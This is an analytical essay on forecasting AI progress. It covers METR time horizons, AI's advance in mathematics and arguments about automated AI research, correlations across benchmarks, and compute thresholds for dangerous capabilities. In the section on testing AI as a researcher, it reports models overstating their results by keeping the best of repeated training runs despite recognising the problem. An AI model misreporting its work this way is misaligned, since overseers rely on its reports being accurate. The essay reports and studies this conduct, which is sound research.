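The time horizon on METR's own software tasks doubled about every four months, which was in the middle of the first group. The time horizon on mathematics contests was among the fastest to grow, doubling about every three months.

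The shape of the software trend carried over to other domains better than its rate or level. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth wherever it could fit a trend, and no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Time horizons grew at similar rates in software, mathematics, science questions and computer use, but about five times more slowly in driving. Time horizons in computer use were also about two years behind those in software. Poor perception may explain some of that gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that one computer-use benchmark's developers examined.

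Ho describes an older example of how far time horizons can differ between domains. Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar analysis to chess and found that computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but no one would have trusted those computers to do a day's work in any other domain.

The similar shape of the trends across domains is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR notes that people may build benchmarks mainly for domains that are about to improve, and that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Driving, the only domain with data from outside a benchmark, improved the slowest. One case measured by a different method can't show that real activities generally improve more slowly than benchmarks, but it gives little support to the assumption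 that they improve as fast.

### From a gap in level or rate to a gap in years

Going from one-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, takes 7.3 doublings of the time horizon. A domain that starts at 36 seconds, a hundred times lower, needs another 6.6.

| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 160 hours | From 36 seconds to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 months | 42 months |
| 4 months | 29 months | 56 months |
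| 7 months | 51 months | 98 months |
| 20 months | 146 months | 279 months |

If time horizons double every four months, a domain a hundredfold behind software reaches the same level only 27 months later. A slower growth rate matters more. A domain that starts level with software but improves at the rate seen in driving would take about 12 years to reach month-long tasks, instead of two and a half.

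A forecast of general automation also depends on the necessary skills at which AI improves most slowly, rather than on typical skills. METR makes this point about automating AI research, and adds that its benchmarks barely measure the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Extending the software trend to the whole economy assumes that AI improves faster at every important skill than it does at driving.

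### Domains where length says little about difficulty

The table also assumes that longer tasks are harder, which isn't true everywhere. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of work. A question about a long film may take no more steps than one about a short clip. When METR counted only the parts of each video a viewer needed to see, it still found no clear relationship between length and success.

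Price was also a poor guide to model performance on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 model did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. The METR note by the paper's author calls this unexplained, since price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs.

METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if most models have a β below 0.25, and suggests reporting plain scores for it instead. The rule is sensible, but it means the evidence for exponential growth comes only from domains where longer tasks tend to be harder.

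### Few long tasks and wide error bars

In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, argues that 14 tasks are far too few to support conclusions about when general AI will arrive. Most of them were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which developers were already training their models to solve. A developer could noticeably raise a model's horizon by improving its performance on one or two of these tasks.

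Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, but it failed all of them, and this pulled the whole curve down.

METR largely accepts the criticism. In its January 2026 revision, it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of them. The paper's author also concedes in the note for METR that the error bars are wide. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

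One defence of the time-horizon trend is that its slope matters more than any single model's horizon. An error that doubles every horizon moves a forecast date by just one doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this defence. It found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check could not rule out an error that grows with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. Such an error would change the slope, and it is hard to detect because there are few human times for long tasks.

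Readers of *How to game the METR plot* also questioned the trend's exponential shape, noting that a small rise in the raw score can produce a large rise in the horizon. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average score rose from about 66% to 75%, while the original estimate of the horizon tripled. A METR employee replied that the trend holds for other choices of curve. The exponential trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate.

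Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore steady growth in the score, expressed in different units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tenfold increases in task length are not equally big steps for a model. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from the choice of units.

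### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet models with one-hour horizons did not take over email. Ho gives three reasons. The first is that software is an unusual domain. The second is reliability. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80%, and extending the curve to 99% gives less than a minute. The third is context, since a good reply may depend on an earlier conversation or on what the sender wants from a project.

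METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need no knowledge of an existing project, so METR compares a model to a new hire or freelancer rather than an experienced employee. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

By late 2026, there was also evidence from real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. According to Newsroom America, models also designed new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

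The largest reported gap between benchmark estimates and real work comes from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. Naam's figures for September 2026 imply horizons at 80% success of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models on the extended METR trend. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch's capability index, not from a METR measurement, and the companies were not all using the best models. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark estimate was still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

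A constant 33-fold gap would delay forecasts by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. In a 2025 reply to Ho, a METR researcher predicted that economically realistic tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI performance on them would improve at a similar rate. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish that the rates differ. If they do, the delay grows with every doubling, and the software trend can't be used to predict when even the research work most similar to the software tasks will be automated.

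## Mathematics: from proofs to forecasts about AI research

Between 2021 and 2025, AI went from failing most competition problems to earning gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, progress that forecasters at first badly underestimated. Some people now expect AI research itself to follow the same course, and they base their forecasts about AI in general on that expectation.

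### A forecast for 2022

In 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters had expected the odds of solving a problem to double in a year, but the odds rose about 14-fold.

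The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as too fast. A second group, which Steinhardt chose for its good record and paid about $2,500, forecast the score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Timing exaggerated the miss, since the record score came out on the forecast's target date. The forecasters also had little data to extrapolate from. One reader recalled that the only published results came from two language models, neither of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Machine learning experts did no better, according to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

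Extending a trend would sometimes have improved forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the worst miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The review's author thinks this was partly because respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed and ignored its existing trend.

### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

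Dwarkesh Patel traces AI's progress in mathematics from 2023 to 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open problems, and one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

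The early part of this timeline makes progress look more sudden than it was, because a model had already solved half of the MATH problems in 2022. The later part is accurate, and the pace has continued. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* described an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through the proof.

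The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

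### Training on answers that a computer can check

Much of this progress came from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has it attempt a problem many times. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the marks are exact and take little effort to produce.

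The method works only if some attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.6%, and the model will usually learn nothing. As the model improves, it begins to solve harder problems some of the time, and those problems then provide a signal too. Research proposals and novels offer no such signal because people have to judge them, which is slow and expensive, and judges disagree.

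Scores in this kind of training rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training:

score = a + b·log₁₀(training)

If b is 15 points, going from 40% to 85% takes 1,000 times as much training. The line would pass 100% soon afterwards, so it has to bend, as Moore's line for speech did.

In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that other companies had published such lines for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw them on a wide variety of tasks. He called this the same scaling as in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, and took it as support for the hypothesis he had held since 2017. But the two patterns have slightly different formulas. Loss in pretraining follows a power law, which looks like a straight line against log training only over a limited range. With an exponent of −0.05, a hundredfold increase in training cuts the loss to 79% of its starting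 value, while a straight line with the same initial slope gives 77%. After a millionfold increase, the figures are 50% and 31%. Patel pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known.

Amodei attributes GPT-2's generality to a move from narrow to broad training data. He also thinks reinforcement learning is repeating that move, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies were paying to teach models individual programs such as Slack if general learning was so close. Amodei replied that the aim was to train on a broad range of tasks, not to cover every skill.

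The weakest point in Amodei's case is the claim that skill at verifiable tasks spreads to other tasks. He said that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" of this kind but gave no measurements. This was also where his own remaining doubt lay. He gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and named planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel as tasks where progress might fall short.

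### Patel's argument

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. By November, largely because of mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument has five premises:

1. AI can solve extremely hard mathematical problems when the answer is checkable, even though it has shown little ability to ask new questions or build theories.
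2. AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, because its goals are measurable and progress comes mostly from persistence and from combining known ideas.
3. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people.
4. Such systems will fit as much progress into one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.
5. Better learning methods help in every domain, so the resulting systems will also improve at tasks that no program can mark.

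Fortner and Translated assumed that every other domain would follow the one they had studied. Patel's inference is more careful because it requires only that AI research follow mathematics, since AI research would then advance the other domains. It also fits what has happened so far. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job, so ability in mathematics has not brought equal ability elsewhere.

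The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can find profound new fields of enquiry. The mathematician Daniel Litt goes further in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), which describes a scenario, explicitly not a prediction, where AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model.

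Patel's main historical example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That is easier to see in hindsight, now that everyone knows which ideas to combine. A study Patel commissioned gives more systematic support. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

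Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in choosing a measure that models cannot game. Patel answered that AI research has good measures, such as loss on text held out from training or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But loss is a reliable guide only while the data and methods stay fixed, so an automated researcher that can change the data could lower the loss without making the model more useful.

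There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

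Even the central estimate is far below what Patel's fourth premise requires. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so making that progress in one year means going about six times the average pace. Patel expects the speed-up to grow as AI takes over more of the work, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

### Two tests of AI as a researcher

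Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat. The human method, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes, was too recent for either model to have seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, while Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

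Both models reported more success than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. If chance moves each score by about one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that the models recognised this problem and went ahead anyway.

This result counts against Patel's second premise more than a failure at open-ended research would, because the task had a clear numerical target. It also supports Wu's warning about gaming. Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it, so both having the idea and carrying it out were difficult. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

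Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents less clearly defined problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when tables of data differ from those a model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use and more money for experiments. The original authors then graded each resulting paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

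The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. But their judgment was poor. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests, and one ended its exploration after 5 of a planned 42 hours. When automated reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

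The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two questions are a small sample. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Blind review has given a more favourable but weak result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the system's developers had entered three papers and one passed, whereas about two of three typical submissions would be accepted.

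### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who worked on what Kirgis and colleagues call the shadow experiment, see a wider pattern in it. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take automated AI research seriously, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. The experiment shows a large gap, but it can't yet show that the gap is growing, because Kirgis and colleagues have run it only with models from one year.

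The boundary between the two kinds of task may also move. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, and open-ended research would become much more like mathematics. In the shadow experiment, the automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

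Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the later part of Patel's argument. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, will set off an explosion in AI progress within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

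They disagree mainly about how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. In a simplified version, every doubling in AI's research ability leads to r further doublings. If r is 0.5, progress stops after two doublings in total, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.9, it stops after ten, a gain of about 1,000-fold. If r is 1 or more, it continues until something else runs out. Progress in mathematics provides almost no evidence about r, because a proof does not make the next model better at finding proofs unless developers train on it. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too thin to justify high confidence in an explosion.

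### Results that would decide between them

Epoch AI and Kapoor's group both plan to repeat their experiments. Patel's second and third premises would be much better supported if new models matched the human gain on most of a dozen recent methods they had never seen, and reported their results honestly. If models kept failing over the next two years while still solving famous problems in mathematics, that would show that a measurable target is not enough.

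Models might also succeed at inventing methods while experts still reject their open-ended papers. The answer would then depend on how much progress at AI companies comes from open-ended work, which Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows. Measurements like METR's could help answer that. If Anthropic's pace rose from two to six times its old level while its models still failed the shadow experiment, open-ended research would evidently not be the bottleneck. METR's current range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to reveal smaller changes.

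Testing the fifth premise would require checking whether methods that AI invents to raise measurable scores also improve work that has no automatic score, such as video editing. Setting the criteria for success beforehand would help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that people dismiss each new achievement and name another that would change their minds. Forecasters who expect rapid progress can change their predicted dates just as easily.

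## Do AI abilities rise together? Evidence from many benchmarks

Patel expects automated AI research to improve models at every kind of work, including work that a program can't grade. One reason to believe this is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If a single underlying ability causes this pattern, a rising curve in one domain is evidence about the rest. But if the cause is that developers are working on every domain at once, the curves will rise together only as long as that work continues in all of them.

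### Correlation, principal components and the general factor

Suppose that six invented models, released over three years, take three tests:

| Model | Year | Coding | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). Coding and mathematics correlate at 0.92, and reading correlates at 0.98 with each.

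A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, after rescaling so that every test has the same spread. The first component uses the weights that capture the most variation between models. Here it is almost a plain average of the three tests and captures 97% of the variation. The other 3% is the difference between coding and mathematics.

Factor analysis is similar, but it describes only the variation that tests share, leaving out whatever is peculiar to one test, such as luck or odd questions. A general factor is a single factor that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

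If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

Even when r is 0, the share is 20% for five tests and about 8% for 12, so shares from studies with different numbers of tests are not directly comparable.

### Results from hundreds of models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used scores for 591 models from an online repository, excluding near-copies. The 12 tests covered common sense, reading, mathematics and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

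This doesn't show that models' abilities are more unified than people's, because the tests were unusually alike. Nine of the 12 came from the MMLU exam questions, and none measured spatial ability. Many were also very long, which reduces the effect of luck. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions. Correlations therefore depend on test length as well as on how similar the subjects are.

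Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, the count depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

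If abilities were separate, tests of the same ability should agree more than tests of different abilities. Epoch AI found only a modest difference: the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which measured capabilities and the rest safety. Capability tests with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no more closely than tests with different labels.

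Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because there is only one ability to measure, or because benchmarks fail to isolate the abilities they are named after. Desai and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since results from tests with the same answer format sometimes agreed more closely than results from tests of the same ability.

### One scale for every benchmark

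Because the correlations are so high, researchers can combine many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to fit this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. No model has to take every test, because shared benchmarks put models on the same scale. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so they would score about 23% and 88% on a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3.

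The scale also predicts METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit it. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But the scale and the time horizons both rise strongly over time, so some agreement was almost certain.

Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully capture capability, as the largest prediction errors show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

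Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half of the variation. Models that score high on the second component tend to do better on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

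The essay describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all. The pattern in Claude's scores is slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, models can still improve broadly, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

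### How much of the factor is release date

In each year of the invented table, the model with the higher coding score has the lower mathematics score. Subtracting each year's average changes the correlation between coding and mathematics from 0.92 to −1. The original correlation arose entirely because later models were better at both.

Newer AI models tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Models from the same period tend to use similar data, methods and amounts of computing power, so two abilities can rise together without either one helping the other.

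Researchers have tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date or model size predicts:

| Study | What it removes | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

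The first row is from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used 19 models and five benchmarks. After the adjustment, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Most of the shared pattern remained, unlike in the invented table.

Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some are near-duplicates. Before any adjustment, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation. Release date explained about half of the variation in general-factor scores (R² = 0.505). After the adjustment, the first component's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall.

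*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu's figures in the table suggest that size explains some of the correlation, but that most of it remains after accounting for size.

The correlation that remains after researchers remove the trend over time may not reflect a single ability. Two models released in the same month can still differ in the quality of their data or the skill of their developers, which would affect all their scores. The trend itself reflects real improvement in later models. Forecasters want to predict that improvement, but a correlation does not explain what drives it.

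Krakauer also compares two periods and concludes that the general factor has weakened. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. But each period has only seven models, and the average score rose from 59% to 80%, which may have left less room for the models to differ. A later figure of 64% comes from only four models.

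### Training one ability at a time

Training experiments are better evidence of whether one ability helps another, because researchers train one ability and measure the others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics made models better at puzzles but often worse at coding. Training on code improved most other abilities in a model that already followed instructions. But it lowered most of them in a model that had learned only to predict text, partly because that model picked up rigid answer formats from the code.

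Models can improve in some domains even when trained on others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little. The paper suggests that the models had already learned much about mathematics, code and science from ordinary text, and that training in other domains helped them use this knowledge. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model improved at mathematics after training on any of four domains, but at logic and puzzles mainly after training on those domains.

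If a model's mathematics improves no matter what a developer trains it on, a rise in its mathematics scores is weak evidence about any other particular ability. However, results from small models may not hold for the largest ones, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the extent of transfer "actively debated".

Targeted training can therefore break a correlation that looks strong across models. In the invented table, a straight line fitted to the scores predicts 87 in mathematics for a model that scores 90 in coding. If a developer trains model D only on code, raising its coding score from 60 to 90, and none of the gain carries over to mathematics, its mathematics score stays at 50, 37 points below the prediction.

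### Correlation now and progress later

A correlation also does not reflect average levels. If every model gained 20 points in coding next year and none in mathematics, the correlation between the two would stay the same. Domains can also progress at similar rates and still have large gaps in level, as the time horizons for software and computer use did.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested prediction across both domains and time. It used transcripts, records of how a model worked through a task, from tasks so easy that the leading earlier models all solved them. A language model compared two correct transcripts of the same task and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how well new models would do on harder tasks.

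They then used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. This table gives the average squared errors for 16 models, so lower is better. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

| Ability predicted | Baseline | Transcripts from the same domain | From coding or cybersecurity | From mathematics | From science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 1.59 |
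| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | – |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | – | – |

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those domains' own transcripts did, but the reverse was not true. Predicting coding ability from mathematics transcripts gave 18 times the error of using coding transcripts, and science transcripts gave 11 times the error. Neither predicted coding ability significantly better than the baseline.

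This experiment measures how much a judge can learn about a model from its transcripts, not whether training in one domain improves another. Coding and cybersecurity tasks involve many steps and tool use, so their transcripts may simply give the judge more evidence. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Patel's argument, which starts from mathematics and infers progress in AI research, a field that involves a lot of coding.

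Predictions also failed for later models, even within mathematics. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 greatly underestimated the first wave of reasoning models in early 2025. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same half-year. A new training method had changed the relation between how a model's work looked and how able it was.

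### How much one score is worth

If two tests have a correlation of r, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in predicting the other to √(1 − r²) of its original size. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73, which leaves 68% of the error. At that correlation, if mathematics scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, a forecaster who knows a model's coding score would still typically be wrong about its mathematics score by about 14 points.

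Zhu tested how much other information helps. The study predicted scores on four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, each time hiding the benchmark in question:

| What the forecaster knows | Typical error, compared with knowing nothing |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 74% |
| Score on one other benchmark | About 61% |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 47% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 43% |

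The second row is a rough calculation from the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data, and the other rows are measured errors. With simple linear methods, using three factors instead of one average raised the share of variation explained from 77% to 81%, but the single average explained more with methods based on decision trees.

One domain's score is therefore useful evidence about another, but a broad set of tests is much better. These error figures apply to current models on tests that developers already care about. They do not show how far a gain in one domain next year will carry over to others, especially to work that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and does not appear in the training data, to see whether its scores still follow general capability. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in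 training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

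## Dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology

Developers and governments want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and they want to know before anyone can use it that way. The most direct tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators often extrapolate from cheaper measures, such as a general capability score, the amount of training compute or a short automated test in the same field.

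The warning has to come early enough to act on. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and needs six months to prepare safeguards. The developer has to start preparing when models can complete 4.8-hour tasks if task length doubles every eight months, or 3.3-hour tasks if it doubles every 4.7 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated both doubling times within three months of each other.

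### Compute thresholds and proxy tests

Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

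These thresholds rely on steps two and four, the assumptions that more compute brings more ability and that dangerous abilities grow along with the rest. Better methods weaken the first assumption. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in 2027 could use about 10^25 operations to match a 2025 model that took 10^26. The new model would fall well below California's threshold.

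A compute threshold can account for better methods by counting them as extra compute. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. A rule like this only sets when to run the expensive tests, so an error usually leads to an unnecessary or late evaluation.

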